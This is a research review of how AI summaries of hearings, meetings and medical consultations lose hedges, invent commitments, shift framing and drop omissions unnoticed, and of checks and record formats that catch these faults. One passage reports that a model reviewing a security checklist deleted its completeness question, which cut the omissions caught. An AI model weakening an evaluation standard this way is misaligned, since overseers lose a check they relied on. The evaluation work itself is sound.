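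In the conversations that Ramnath and colleagues studied, 20.8% of the summaries presented a speaker's claim as fact. In one example, an assistant says that it is looking up a recipe, and the summary reports that it "began looking up a recipe", although nothing in the conversation shows that it did. If an official said "we are reviewing those complaints", a hearing summary would make the same error by reporting that the agency was reviewing them. The researchers consider this acceptable when little is at stake, but in a hearing the committee may want to establish whether the review exists.

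They also count it as an error when a summary turns a question into a statement, because this changes the meaning. This would be a particular risk when members phrase accusations as questions, which a summary could easily turn into statements such as "The hearing examined the agency's failure to act."

A simple instruction may prevent some of these errors. Bhardwaj and colleagues told their model to begin every summary with "According to the witness". That works when there is only one witness, but in a dispute each sentence needs its own attribution, because the next claim may come from the other side.

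### False agreement and invented commitments

A model can attribute every claim correctly and still make the two sides seem closer than they were. *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation* (2026) describes how summaries of conflicting opinions can "project a consensus that does not exist". In the constructed exchange, a summary might say that the member and the witness both stressed the importance of safety. This would be accurate, but it would replace their dispute with the one thing they had in common. But the paper also reports that strong models such as GPT-5 can summarise disagreements reasonably well.

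*Evaluation-as-Search* (2026) lists related failures of AI meeting assistants, which may attribute an objection to the wrong participant, present a tentative discussion as a decision, or invent a deadline for a task that nobody clearly took on. The witness in the constructed exchange said they were "happy to send" the dates of the evaluations. If a summary reported that the company "will provide the dates by Friday", a committee might later accuse the witness of breaking a promise they never made.

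### How often summaries change the framing

Framing is the slant that selection, emphasis and wording give to the same facts. In *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025) measured one aspect of framing by having GPT-4o-mini label texts and their summaries as positive, neutral or negative. They counted the framing as changed if a summary's label differed from that of its source text.

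Three of the models changed the framing in 14.5% to 16% of their summaries of 1,000 product reviews, and the fourth, Phi-3-mini, changed it in 34.5%. For 1,000 NPR and CNN interviews, which are closer to hearings, all four models changed the framing in 21.9% to 26.2% of summaries. Almost all of the changes in the interviews were to or from neutral. Negative interviews became neutral (8.9% to 13.1%) somewhat more often than neutral ones became negative (7.3% to 8.6%).

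These models are now old, and three of the four are small. Some of the changes may be labelling noise, because a mildly critical interview could reasonably be labelled either neutral or negative. For hearings, the more important limitation is that one label covers the whole text. "The member accused the company of overruling its safety team" and "The witness rejected the member's account of a draft memo" are both somewhat negative, but they present the exchange from different sides. A summary could replace one with the other and keep the same label.

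Pastorino and Moosavi (2025), in *Frame In, Frame Out*, used a broader definition, counting a summary as framed if it made one interpretation of an event more prominent through what it emphasised, whom it blamed or which words it used. They compared 27 systems' one-sentence summaries of BBC articles with those people had written for the same articles.

In one example, the human-written sentence lists the kinds of meat sold as burgers and sausages in South Africa and ends with "a study says". In a model's version, the country "has been hit by a growing scandal". The model added a judgement and dropped the attribution, so the reader can't tell where the claim came from.

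Three OpenAI models classified each of 15,499 summaries as framed or unframed by vote, and an expert labelled 320 of them as a check. The expert agreed with 77.8% of the "framed" labels but also found framing in 16.3% of the summaries labelled unframed. The researchers used these two figures to correct their estimates, so no system's estimated rate can fall below 16.3% or rise above 77.8%. This may make the systems look more alike than they are.

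Larger models such as GPT-4, Claude and Llama often framed the news more than people did. The difference was clearest in political news, where people framed about 53% of their own sentences and nearly all of the more capable models exceeded that. Many also exceeded the human rate of 31% for health and science. Smaller models often had lower rates, partly because their summaries were so poor that there was little framing to detect.

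Within a family of models, the larger versions framed slightly less, so size doesn't seem to be the main cause. Systems further trained on BBC summaries had framing rates roughly 8 to 19 percentage points lower than the same systems without that training. If this holds for newer models, an institution might reduce framing by including its own neutral summaries as examples in the prompt, although the researchers did not test this.

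A BBC summary has to fit an entire article into one sentence, so some emphasis is unavoidable. A longer summary of a hearing has more room for both sides. But participants in hearings often use framing of their own, and a faithful summary has to report it. If a member calls the company's decision reckless, removing the word would make the exchange sound milder than it was. The summary should attribute the word to the member and include any reply from the witness. A test that labels a whole summary as framed or not would have to distinguish slant the model added from slant it correctly attributed.

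### Whether the reader would decide differently

Another test of a summary is whether it leads to the same decision as the full text. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Summaries Distort Decisions*, tried this on 297 earnings calls, in which executives present their company's results and answer financial analysts' questions. GPT-5.4-mini reduced each call to about 5% of its length. Two other models then read the full call and the summary separately and judged from each whether the company's prospects looked good, bad or neutral.

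The summary changed the verdict in 24.9% of cases. Models don't always give the same answer twice, so the researchers also had them reread the full call, which changed the verdict in only 5.7% of cases. Summaries by different models did not all shift verdicts in the same direction. Asking the models to keep caveats and comparisons in their summaries lowered the 24.9% rate only slightly, to 22.1%.

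To find out what the summaries had lost, the researchers took those that had changed a verdict and added back some of the caveats and comparisons the model had left out. This restored the original verdict in 33% of cases, compared with 19% to 27% when they added other facts. Lost qualifications therefore seem to explain part of the problem, but less than one might expect.

Earnings calls resemble hearings more than most of the texts in these experiments, because executives in both have reasons to sound confident and avoid damaging questions. But analysts are usually much more polite than committee members, and the readers in this study were models rather than people. The equivalent decision for a hearing would be whether to ask the witness the question again.

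## Tests of whether automatic checks notice what is missing

Comparing a summary with a three-hour transcript by hand is slow, so developers and researchers mostly use software to check AI summaries. Most of these checks are much better at detecting errors than omissions. This is a serious weakness for hearings, because a summary that leaves out a question also leaves out the fact that the witness didn't answer it. Checks do better when they start from a list of what the summary should contain, but in a 2026 test on medical notes, even the best of them missed more than 60% of the notes with an omission.

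### Comparing words and meanings

ROUGE, one of the older measures, counts the words or short phrases that a summary shares with another text, such as the source or a human-written summary. One version, ROUGE-2, counts pairs of neighbouring words. In the constructed exchange, the witness said, "I believe some evaluations were run." The summary "Some evaluations were run" contains three word pairs, all of which occur in the reply. "The witness believed that some evaluations had taken place" contains eight, of which only "some evaluations" occurs in the reply. The first summary therefore scores much higher on ROUGE-2, although only the second keeps the witness's hedge.

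BERTScore compares words by meaning, so it penalises paraphrase less, but it doesn't check who said what. Cunningham and colleagues, who used it in their study of European Parliament debates, demonstrate the problem with their invented debate about doughnuts. John says, "I strongly support the proposal to spend more money on doughnuts." Paul says, "I believe that the proposal is a waste of money." Ringo says, "I think the money should be spent on pastries." The researchers scored four summaries:

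| Summary | ROUGE-2 | BERTScore, whole summary | BERTScore, speaker by speaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| John's and Paul's opinions reversed | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.50 |
| Ringo left out | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.51 |
| Fair paraphrase | 0.07 | 0.62 | 0.56 |

The version that reverses two people's opinions gets a whole-summary BERTScore of 0.72, while the fair paraphrase gets only 0.62. The reversed version probably scores well because it contains nearly all the right words, though next to the wrong names. Any pass mark low enough to accept the paraphrase would also accept both faulty summaries. Scoring each speaker separately puts the faulty summaries below the paraphrase, but only by 0.05 or 0.06.

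All of these measures would probably also penalise a summary for correctly reporting that a witness did not answer the question, while a sentence that repeated the witness's reply would match that reply almost perfectly.

### Checking each sentence for support

Newer checks test whether the source supports the summary. An entailment model classifies a source passage as supporting a summary sentence, contradicting it or doing neither. A question-answering check generates questions from one text, answers them from both, and compares the answers. An LLM judge is given both texts with instructions in ordinary language, and returns a verdict or a score.

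In *Cross-Lingual LLM-Judge Transfer via Evaluation Decomposition* (2026), Sheth, Jonke and colleagues had Qwen3-235B, a large open model, judge whether news summaries in eight languages were faithful. With a simple prompt, its balanced accuracy against human labels averaged 70%, compared with 50% for guessing.

Even a perfect check of whether the transcript supports each sentence in a summary would miss omissions. Suppose the transcript supports all ten sentences of a summary. If someone deletes one, the transcript still supports the other nine, unless one of those depended on the deleted sentence for its meaning. Even a summary consisting only of "The committee questioned the head of a technology company" would get a perfect score.

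To find an omission, a check has to start from the source and test whether each part of it appears in the summary. But a summary is supposed to leave out most of the source, so a person or a model has to decide which parts belong.

Question-answering checks can test the summary against the transcript or the transcript against the summary, and a hearing already contains questions they can use. A program could take the member's question about testing before the March release and try to answer it from both texts. If the summary claimed that the witness had "defended the company's testing before release", the program would probably answer "yes" from the summary and find no answer in the transcript, which would reveal the error. But if the summary left out the exchange, the program would find no answer in either text and might count that as agreement. A check for hearings therefore has to distinguish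 a summary that reports the lack of an answer from one that doesn't mention the question.

### An omission test on medical notes

The most direct evidence comes from AI scribes, programs that turn a recorded medical consultation into a clinical note. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) tested whether LLM judges could detect that something was missing from a note.

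To create notes with known omissions, the researchers had models list the facts in each transcript, repaired the clinician's note until it contained them all, and then removed one fact. The repairs were needed because, when the researchers audited 98 clinicians' notes against the transcripts, every one had at least one material discrepancy. This process produced 298 pairs of notes that differed only by an omission. In another 202 pairs, one note contained an added or altered statement.

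Of 126 attempts to remove every trace of a fact from a note, 55 failed, mostly because the fact was still there in some form or the note no longer read naturally. The researchers therefore also included pairs in which a fragment or a full restatement of the fact remained elsewhere.

The researchers tested eight judge designs, which varied in three ways. The judge checked either only that the transcript supported the note or also that nothing important was missing. It either answered yes or no or gave a score from 0 to 10. The researchers either asked it once or combined eight answers. Their main measure was how often the judge scored the flawed note below the correct version, with ties counting as half. If a judge ranked 40 of 100 pairs correctly, tied on 40 and ranked 20 the wrong way round, it would score 0.60, compared with 0.50 for guessing.

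| What the judge checked | Answer | Times asked | Added or altered content | Omissions | Notes with an omission flagged | Correct notes flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support | Yes/no | 1 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 9.6% | 8.9% |
| Support | Yes/no | 8 | 0.90 | 0.51 | 9.6% | 7.4% |
| Support | Score | 1 | 0.91 | 0.55 | 1.0% | 1.5% |
| Support | Score | 8 | 0.94 | 0.58 | 2.4% | 2.1% |
| Support and completeness | Yes/no | 1 | 0.79 | 0.54 | 40.3% | 31.8% |
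| Support and completeness | Yes/no | 8 | 0.87 | 0.59 | 42.3% | 32.1% |
| Support and completeness | Score | 1 | 0.90 | 0.59 | 4.7% | 5.7% |
| Support and completeness | Score | 8 | 0.94 | 0.63 | 8.3% | 6.5% |

The judges scored between 0.79 and 0.94 on added or altered content, but only between 0.50 and 0.63 on omissions. The last two columns matter more in practice, because a real user has one note and no correct version to compare it with. When the judge had to answer yes or no about completeness, it flagged about 40% of the notes with an omission and 32% of the correct ones. It flagged more notes overall but did not get much better at telling the two kinds apart.

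Changing the instructions helped only a little. Fox works at Composo, and the prompt for the company's own LLM judge stated that omissions were not errors. Deleting this line did not help. Adding an instruction to report omissions raised the share of omissions caught from 13% to 26%, but the judge still flagged 12% of the correct notes.

Fox and colleagues argue that the judges fail because an omission, unlike a false statement in a note, gives them nothing specific to compare with the transcript. They cite an earlier study in which models found inserted text much more reliably than deleted text, even when they had the original document. Doctors don't seem to share this weakness. In another study that Fox and colleagues cite, physicians who reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients missed most errors, but caught omissions about as often as other objective errors.

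These results came from one GPT-family model, run without reasoning to keep costs low. With a large reasoning budget, one of the eight designs improved from 0.57 to 0.67 on omissions in a smaller set of pairs, but it also got better at finding added and altered content, so the gap did not close. A Gemini model with one of the completeness prompts caught about 20% of omissions while flagging under 4% of correct notes. Stronger models may therefore reduce the problem, but being good at finding false statements doesn't show that a judge can find omissions.

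### Making a list before checking

The researchers had much more success when they replaced the open question with many specific ones. Their method has four steps:

1. A model reads only the transcript and lists the important facts, about 39 per note.
2. Another model removes unsupported or duplicate facts and grades how serious it would be to omit each of the others.
3. For each fact, a model decides whether it is present in the note, and takes a second look at any that seem absent.
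4. A program flags the note if any fact graded critical is missing.

This method flagged 24.6% of the notes with an omission and 2.7% of the correct ones. It caught 39.7% of the omissions that the researchers graded as critical. Unlike a score, each flag includes the missing fact, so a person can check it in a few seconds.

A cheaper version put the same procedure into a single prompt and let the model reason. It caught 36.9% of the notes with an omission but also flagged 6.2% of the correct ones, and it returned only a number. When a note stated a fact twice and the researchers removed one statement, the first version caught none of the 57 cases and the second caught four. These misses matter less because a reader could still find the fact elsewhere in the note.

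At the same false-alarm rate, the fourth step, acting on individual critical facts, caught 2.7 times as many omissions as averaging the results for all the facts. When the researchers used the average, correct notes had a coverage score of 0.953 and notes with an omission 0.929. One missing fact among 38 hardly changes an average, even if it is a serious allergy. A coverage score for a hearing would have the same problem, since a summary could include 37 routine facts and leave out the one question the committee had called the witness to answer.

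This success calls for caution because the researchers built the test by listing facts and removing them, which might unfairly favor a method that begins by listing facts. They answer that a separate, simpler list-based method, with its own prompts and facts extracted by a different model, ranked pairs about as well. A physician also sided with the list method on all ten notes where it disagreed with the best ordinary judge, but the physician was a co-author.

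### How often real notes leave something out

In a companion study, *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran 142 consultations through three commercial scribes and examined the resulting 565 notes. They found at least one verified failure in 31.3% of the notes and an omission in 15.4%.

Suppose that 15 of 100 notes contain an omission and that the four-step method does as well as it did in the test. It will flag about four of the 15, along with about two correct notes, so a flag is useful evidence of an omission. About 11 of the 94 notes that pass will still contain an omission, so passing the check reduces the chance of one only from 15% to 12%.

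The census also shows how much an error rate depends on the standard for counting errors. Before counting a possible error, the researchers had two models try to refute it and a third settle disagreements. The models upheld 9.3% of a sample of possible errors under a strict instruction to refute anything they defensibly could, and 79% under a lenient instruction with everything else unchanged. Similarly, two studies of hearing summaries could report very different error rates for identical summaries if only one counted "spoke of a commitment to safety when asked about testing" as recording a non-answer.

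Both studies have models decide which facts are important. *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) instead bases this on what doctors included in past summaries. It uses 5,000 hospital admissions, each with its full notes and a doctor's summary of the stay. A model learned to predict which sentences in the notes a doctor would have reflected in the summary. For a new AI summary, the system picks the 100 sentences a doctor would most likely have used, and an LLM judge checks whether the summary covers each one.

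Two doctors reviewed up to ten suggested omissions per summary for 25 admissions. At least one doctor confirmed an average of 5.6 meaningful omissions per summary from OmitEHR, compared with 3.3 from a system that relied on an LLM to judge importance. OmitEHR cost between $0.03 and $0.13 per summary, which is cheap enough for routine use, but more than 40% of its suggestions were not confirmed by either doctor.

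### How far medical notes resemble testimony

A consultation and a hearing are both long spoken exchanges in which one person asks most of the questions, and people who were not there will act on the written account. Some of the scribes' errors could also occur in summaries of hearings. Two of the three products recorded what a patient had said over the telephone as physical examination findings, much as a summary might report a witness's claim as established fact. Two products also recorded a treatment that the clinician had explicitly taken back, as a summary might report a witness's first answer and ignore the correction.

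Doctor and patient, however, usually want the same thing from a consultation. A patient may forget or hold something back, but rarely tries to avoid answering. Doctors also broadly agree on what a note should contain, such as allergies and medicines. Even so, when Fox and colleagues had two models grade the importance of the same details without written criteria, the models' agreement was barely above chance (0.18, where 1 is perfect). A written guide raised agreement between two graders to 0.66. Members of opposing parties would probably find it harder to agree on which unanswered questions were critical.

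The biggest difference is that an allergy omitted from a summary is still in the transcript, where a model can find it and put it on a list, whereas the answer to an evaded question is in neither. A summary could therefore cover every item on the list without mentioning that a question went unanswered, as with the lists of key facts for depositions.

The list method could still work for hearings if it listed questions instead of facts. For each question that sought specific information, a model would record what the member asked for and whether the witness supplied it, then check how the summary handled the exchange. Finding the questions should be easier than deciding which of a patient's remarks are medically important. But Tran and Dinh found that models often mistake dodges for answers. The list would then record those dodges as answers, and a summary would score higher for repeating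 the mistake.

Lin and colleagues' approach has a different weakness. A committee could train a similar system on its own staff's summaries, but the system would copy the staff's habits. If the staff had rarely reported non-answers, the system would learn that unanswered questions don't belong in a summary.

### Measuring the balance of an argument

A summary can also mislead by keeping one side's arguments and dropping the other's. Cunningham, Cross and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Driven Summarisation of Parliamentary Debates with Computational Argumentation*, try to detect this by drawing a graph of the debate. Each proposal and each argument from a speech is a point on the graph, and links show which arguments support or attack a proposal or another argument.

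Every proposal starts with a strength of 0.5, and arguments move it towards 1 or 0. In the researchers' examples, each argument starts at 0.2, and two arguments on the same side with strengths *a* and *b* combine to *a* + *b* − *ab*. The strength of the proposal is then

0.5 + 0.5 × (combined support − combined attack)

Suppose one argument supports a proposal and two attack it. The support is 0.2 and the attack is 0.2 + 0.2 − 0.04 = 0.36, so the proposal's strength is 0.42, which indicates slight opposition overall. If a summary keeps only the supporting argument, the strength rises to 0.60 and the proposal appears to have had support.

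Balance-consistency, the paper's most useful measure for this purpose, is the share of proposals whose balance stays on the same side of 0.5 in the summary as in the debate. In the paper's small example, a debate has two proposals and six arguments. The first proposal faces opposition overall and the second has support. One summary keeps four arguments but loses the opposition to the first proposal, so only one proposal stays on the same side and the summary scores 0.50. A shorter summary keeps only three arguments but preserves both balances, so it scores 1.00.

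A summary can get a perfect score and still leave out one side. According to the figures in the same example, the summary that scored 1.00 dropped the only argument in favour of the first proposal. This made the opposition look unanimous, but the proposal stayed on the same side of 0.5.

The researchers then applied their measures to summaries of two European Parliament debates by two Claude models:

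| Measure | Debate 1, Sonnet | Debate 1, Haiku | Debate 2, Sonnet | Debate 2, Haiku |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERTScore | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Entailment | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.59 | 0.56 |
| Balance-consistency | 0.26 | 0.19 | 0.53 | 0.47 |

BERTScore is nearly the same for all four summaries, while balance-consistency ranges from 0.19 to 0.53. One proposal was for EU institutions and member states to continue a programme of better regulation. Its strength was 0.47 in the debate, 0.54 in the Sonnet summary and 0.89 in the Haiku summary. The Haiku summary kept three arguments for the proposal and only one against, so a reader would think that hardly anyone had objected.

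The low scores exaggerate the problem somewhat. A proposal with a strength of 0.50 in the debate counts as a failure if it comes out at 0.52, just as it would at 0.90. Claude Haiku also drew the graphs, and it classified only 68% of argument pairs correctly in a separate test. Some of its links are doubtful, such as treating a remark that isolation was not an option for Europe as support for the regulation programme. This is a promising demonstration, but two debates are too few to estimate how often summaries lose the balance.

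An oversight hearing often has no proposals to build the graph around, but contested claims could replace them. In the constructed exchange, the claim might be that the company refused its safety team's request. The memo supports this claim and the witness's denial attacks it, so its strength stays at 0.50. The summary that presents the memo as fact omits the denial, which raises the strength to 0.60, so the measure would detect that error. It would be much less useful for the question about testing, because a non-answer neither supports nor attacks anything. A model might even classify the "deep commitment to safety" as support for the claim that the company had tested its system.

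### Checklists that ask about certainty

Another way to make a judge more specific is to give it a checklist. Sheth and colleagues had a model write 30 questions about summaries. Six concern certainty, including whether the summary drops hedges such as "may" or "suggests" and so overstates a conclusion, and whether it presents a tentative claim as definite. Using the full checklist, with a small program trained on English examples to weigh the answers, raised average accuracy on news summaries from 70% to 75%. The result doesn't show how much the certainty questions contributed, and none of the 30 questions covers whether the summary reports that a question went unanswered.

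*Rubrics Carry the Standard* (Asgari, Ying and colleagues, 2026) comes closer. One of the ten checks in its list for summaries of conversations and meetings tests whether tentative plans, questions and open issues keep that status or turn into decisions and facts. Another tests whether the summary claims more agreement than the participants showed. Both checks suit a summary that says a witness "defended" testing they never described. But the instructions for writing the checklist stated that "leaving information out is fine", so a summary that dropped the whole exchange would pass.

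A checklist can also reject more good summaries. In this study, a summary had to pass every check. If each of ten checks wrongly fails 5% of good summaries, and the errors are independent, only about 60% of good summaries will pass. On the conversations and meetings, the ten checks caught 84% of the inconsistent summaries, compared with 76% for a judge without a checklist. But they passed only 77% of the consistent ones, compared with 91% for the judge.

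Asgari and colleagues also tested omissions directly, using reports on security weaknesses in invented computer systems. When nobody asked the judges to check for completeness, Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed every report that had missed a weakness, and Claude Opus 5.5 passed 75% of them. When a later checklist included an open question about whether the report mentioned every other real weakness, the judge caught all 12 omissions that the original checks had not anticipated.

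This seems to contradict the result on medical notes, where open questions about completeness hardly helped. The results probably differ because each computer system came with an inventory of about six short lines, which gave the judge a list to work through, while a judge with a medical transcript had to make its own.

A checklist's standard can also change without anyone intending it. When Claude Opus reviewed the security checklist for ambiguities and gaps, it deleted the open question about completeness for nearly every system, in one case calling it "vague". The share of unanticipated omissions caught fell from 100% to 25% in one run and 8% in another. In a separate test on news summaries and answers to questions, a model revised its checklist to match human judgements of faithfulness, and the new version accepted a moderately stronger or weaker hedge if the direction stayed the same.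 That may be reasonable for a news summary, but it would let "I believe some evaluations were run" become "some evaluations were run". A committee that wanted a stricter standard would need examples labelled by people who applied it, and should not let a model rewrite the checks unsupervised.

### A possible score for non-answers

None of these checks counts what a summary does with unanswered questions. The following score is an illustration, and the numbers are invented.

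Suppose that two people read a hearing transcript and agree on 15 questions that sought specific information, that the witness had a fair chance to answer, and that went unanswered. They then compare these questions with an AI summary. The summary records three of them as unanswered, turns four into positions and drops eight:

| Treatment of the non-answer | Number | Rate | Likely result of a support check |
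|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded as unanswered | 3 | 20% | May fail, because no single line in the transcript says that the witness did not answer |
| Turned into a position | 4 | 27% | Passes if the sentence keeps close to the witness's words |
| Dropped | 8 | 53% | No sentence to check |

A support check could easily pass this summary. The eight dropped questions cannot affect the result. The four false positions might read like "On testing before the March release, the witness stressed the company's deep commitment to safety," which the transcript fully supports. Only the three sentences that correctly report a non-answer are at much risk of being rejected. If the check rejected them and a developer removed them to improve the score, the share of non-answers recorded would fall from 20% to zero.

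The three rates should stay separate. A 200-word summary can't mention 15 unanswered questions, so a high drop rate may be reasonable if the summary keeps the most important ones, but a short length doesn't justify turning a non-answer into a position. If one summary recorded three of the 15 and dropped 12, and another recorded three and turned 12 into positions, both would have recorded 20%, but the second would mislead readers far more.

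The score also needs to count false non-answers, which are questions that the witness answered but the summary reports as unanswered. Otherwise, a model could get a perfect score by writing that the witness had answered nothing. If the example summary reported five non-answers and only three were real, the other two would be unfair to the witness.

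## Experiments with formats that keep qualifications

A developer can change the format in which a model records testimony, instead of looking for lost hedges after it has written a summary. In a small set of experiments from 2026, qualifications survived more often in labelled fields than in brackets after the claim. The labels helped least with claims whose sources disagreed, which are common in hearings. Nobody appears to have tried labelled fields on hearings.

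### Labelled fields against brackets

AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision, often keep short notes on earlier conversations instead of rereading them in full. In *Explicit, Not Longer*, Kwon (2026) tested whether the form of a note affects what remains when a model shortens it.

The test used 60 claims about subjects such as office projects, medicine and news. Each claim came in two forms, with the same source and the same degree of certainty. Applied to the constructed exchange, the labelled form would look roughly like this:

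> Some evaluations were run
>
> SOURCE: the witness
>
> CERTAINTY: believed, not confirmed

The bracketed form would be "Some evaluations were run (per the witness; believed, not confirmed)."

A model then had to compress the claim and seven unrelated notes, such as the time of a weekly meeting, into 25 words, or 12 in a harder condition. The 25-word limit allows about three words per item, close to the four per exchange in a 200-word summary of 50 exchanges, so the pressure to cut was realistic even if the notes were not. A second copy of the model received only the compressed text and the claim to look for, and judged whether the text stated the claim as an established fact, qualified it, or omitted it.

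| Model | Qualification kept, labelled fields | Qualification kept, brackets | Claims that did better with labels | Claims that did better with brackets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 30.3% | 14.4% | 37 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 56.1% | 40.8% | 30 | 8 |

Each percentage covers 360 trials, and the remaining claims tied. Even with labels, Haiku lost the qualification or the whole claim in most trials.

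With the 25-word limit, the labels also made Haiku less likely to state claims as fact without their qualifications. It did this to 28% of the bracketed claims but only 11% of the labelled ones. It dropped about half of the claims in either format (52% of the bracketed and 45% of the labelled). Stating fewer claims as unqualified fact would be a real improvement in summaries of hearings.

### Which part of the format mattered

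The two forms differ in several ways, so Kwon also tested versions in between. The table shows, in percentage points, how much each change raised or lowered the share of trials in which the qualification survived. The examples adapt the test's wording to the constructed exchange.

| Change to the note | Example of the new wording | Haiku 4.5 | Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move the details from brackets to separate lines | "from the witness" on its own line | +6.1 | +2.5 |
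| Label those lines | "SOURCE: the witness" | +9.7 | +12.8 |
| Remove the brackets but keep the short phrases | "Per the witness; not confirmed." | +6.7 | +12.8 |
| Turn the short phrases into full sentences | "This came from the witness. It is not confirmed." | +12.5 | +0.6 |
| Add irrelevant words after the brackets | "Filed with the rest." | +0.8 | −10.3 |

Labels helped on both models, but extra length didn't help on either. The extra words may be harmless, since a word-matching program used as a cross-check showed a slight benefit from them on Sonnet. That program can't detect a label such as "CERTAINTY: rumor", so the evidence for labels depends on the judgement of Claude models.

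Full sentences did about as well overall as labelled fields, but the experiment was too small to show that the two are equally good. Someone who doesn't want to use a form could instead give the qualification its own sentence, such as "The witness was not certain of this."

Restoring lost qualifications in brackets seems much less useful. In a pilot with ten notes, Kwon had a model do this before compression. It changed eight notes, but none of the final results improved because the compressing model removed the bracketed qualifications.

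Labels are also easier for a program to check than ordinary prose, because it only has to test whether a field is empty, not recognise a hedge in any wording. In *FACTWASH* (2026), Kwon tested word lists on sentences that other researchers had annotated. The lists found 94% of negations but only 66% of hedges and 49% of attributions, since English has few ways to say "not" and many ways to say "someone told me". On a smaller sample, asking a language model about each sentence raised the share found by 17 percentage points for hedges and 15 for attributions.

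### Limits, and what happens when sources disagree

Kwon, an independent researcher, worked alone and wrote all 60 claims. The notes were short and synthetic, both models came from Anthropic, and the labels made little difference when the word limit was looser. The only human check on the model's scoring was Kwon's own labelling of 50 results, which agreed with the model in 86% of cases.

The paper also lists nine claims that the author withdrew, including three that had been the title claims of earlier drafts. In one draft, the author used only ten claims and concluded that labels did not help Sonnet. With 60 claims, the labels' advantage on Sonnet rose from 3.7 to 15.3 points. The author was right to report this, and the change shows how easily a small set of examples can mislead.

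A second test is the best evidence that the main result is not another such accident. Kwon published a prediction, wrote 60 new claims and ran the experiment once on Haiku. The qualification survived in 28.6% of trials with labels and 13.1% with brackets. All the experiments together cost less than $14 in model fees, so repeating them with real testimony and other companies' models would be cheap.

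The results for disputed claims are the most worrying for hearings. For the seven original claims whose sources disagreed, the advantage of labels was smaller on Haiku and almost disappeared on Sonnet. In one example, sales staff said a company's Helsinki office was responsible for a client, while the account plan listed Berlin. The form had only one field for the source, so both accounts had to fit in one phrase, which a model could cut as easily as a bracketed remark. A form with room for several sources might solve this, but Kwon did not test one.

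### A record for one exchange

A form for hearings needs more fields than Kwon's, and it must keep the question separate from the reply. *Aspect Classification for Legal Depositions* (2020) describes earlier work that merged each question and answer into a statement before summarising, with poor results. Merging would be especially risky with evasive testimony, because it would push the model to turn a non-answer into a position.

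This is how a record of the constructed exchange might look. The page and line numbers are invented.

| Field | Testing before release | The memo |
|---|---|---|
| Question or claim | Did the company test the system before releasing it in March? | The company refused its safety team's request for six more weeks |
| Who asked or claimed it | The member, twice | The member, citing an internal memo |
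| Status of the answer | Not answered | Disputed |
| Witness's exact words | "We have a deep commitment to safety"; "I believe some evaluations were run" | "I would dispute that. That memo is one employee's draft" |
| Stated certainty | "I believe" | Firm denial |
| Who disputes it | Nobody | The witness |
| What the witness promised | To send the dates of the evaluations | Nothing |
| Transcript reference | Page 41, lines 3–12 | Page 41, lines 13–19 |

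The model would then write the summary from the record:

> The witness was asked twice whether the company had tested the system before its March release and did not say (page 41, lines 3–12). The witness said, "I believe some evaluations were run," and offered to send the dates. The member said that, according to an internal memo, the company had refused to give its safety team six more weeks. The witness disputed this (page 41, lines 13–19).

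The member and the witness have separate fields, so the model doesn't have to fit their disagreement into one phrase. The certainty field contains the witness's own words instead of a score. The status field uses "not answered" rather than "evaded", because a transcript rarely shows a witness's motive. The form also needs an "unclear" status for replies that careful readers could interpret as either answering the question or not.

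This design resembles the staged summaries of European Parliament debates, except that each form covers a question together with its reply. It also resembles the lists of facts that helped to find omissions in medical notes. But nobody appears to have tested the whole design on a hearing. The nearest test is another of Kwon's pilots, in which a model filled in a four-field form itself. The share of notes that kept their qualifications rose from three in ten to seven in ten, which is encouraging, but the sample is far too small to rely on.

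The format also takes space. The summary above has 64 words, so covering 15 exchanges at that length would take almost 1,000. In a 200-word summary, the model would still have to choose the most important records, but it could attach the full table for readers who want the rest.

### Errors in the record

A neat table can make a mistake look official. If the model enters "not answered" for a question the witness answered, the summary will repeat the false accusation and cite a page number for it.

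*CSE-UOI at SemEval-2026 Task 6* (Tzouvaras, Skianis and Voulodimos, 2026) describes a system of Grok and Gemini models that tied for the second-best clarity score in the competition on presidential interviews. On the older set of 308 question-answer pairs, the system labelled 25 of the 79 clear replies ambivalent and none a clear non-reply. A record that counted every ambivalent reply as "not answered" would therefore wrongly list nearly a third of the clear replies that way. It is safer to mark ambivalent replies "unclear" and quote them.

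The system was wrong on 11% of the pairs that all three annotators had labelled the same way, and on 33% of those where one annotator disagreed. A committee could use disagreement between models to decide what a person should check. Before a final correction step, the Grok and Gemini models disagreed on 50 of the 308 pairs. Their combined label was wrong on 20 of these, and on about 40 of the pairs where they agreed. A person who reviewed only the disagreements would find about a third of the errors by reading about a sixth of the pairs.

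Mistakes can also occur earlier, when software divides the transcript into exchanges. Rudra and colleagues checked 5,000 speaking turns that their program had extracted from congressional hearings and found 94% correct. Most errors merged separate turns, which could attribute a member's accusation to the witness. The program labelled about 87% of turns correctly as questions or answers, and most of its mistakes concerned questions. It used small language models, and current models would probably do better.

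Asking another model to approve the record may not help much. *Memory Is a Derivation* (2026) describes a test on 391 notes from an AI agent's memory. The agent's conversations did not support 78 of them. A Qwen model accepted 85% of these unsupported notes when it saw only the passages they cited, and 81% when it saw more of the conversation. It accepted 77% under a more detailed procedure, but the improvement could be due to chance.

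The model did accept more of the valid notes with incomplete citations when it saw more of the conversation (94%, up from 82%). The transcript reference for a non-answer should therefore cover everything from the first question to the last reply.

### When another model reads the summary

A committee's staff may give a summary to another AI tool, for example to draft follow-up questions. In *Manufactured Confidence* (2026), Kwon tested how models act on qualified notes. Five models decided on requests for access to a computer system, using a note with the false claim that a user called Alice was an administrator. When the claim was unqualified, every model wrongly granted access in 81% of trials. Attributing it to a user ("a user states") made almost no difference to four of the models. When the claim was that Alice was "probably" an administrator, the rate fell to between 0 and 40%.

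Some qualifications worked much less well. Most of the models treated claims marked "reportedly" as flat statements. In a related test, two of the five ignored a separate warning that the information was unverified. A label may therefore help preserve a qualification during compression without affecting what the next model does with it. The final summary should put the doubt in the sentence itself, as in "the witness believed", and put a denial right after the claim it disputes.

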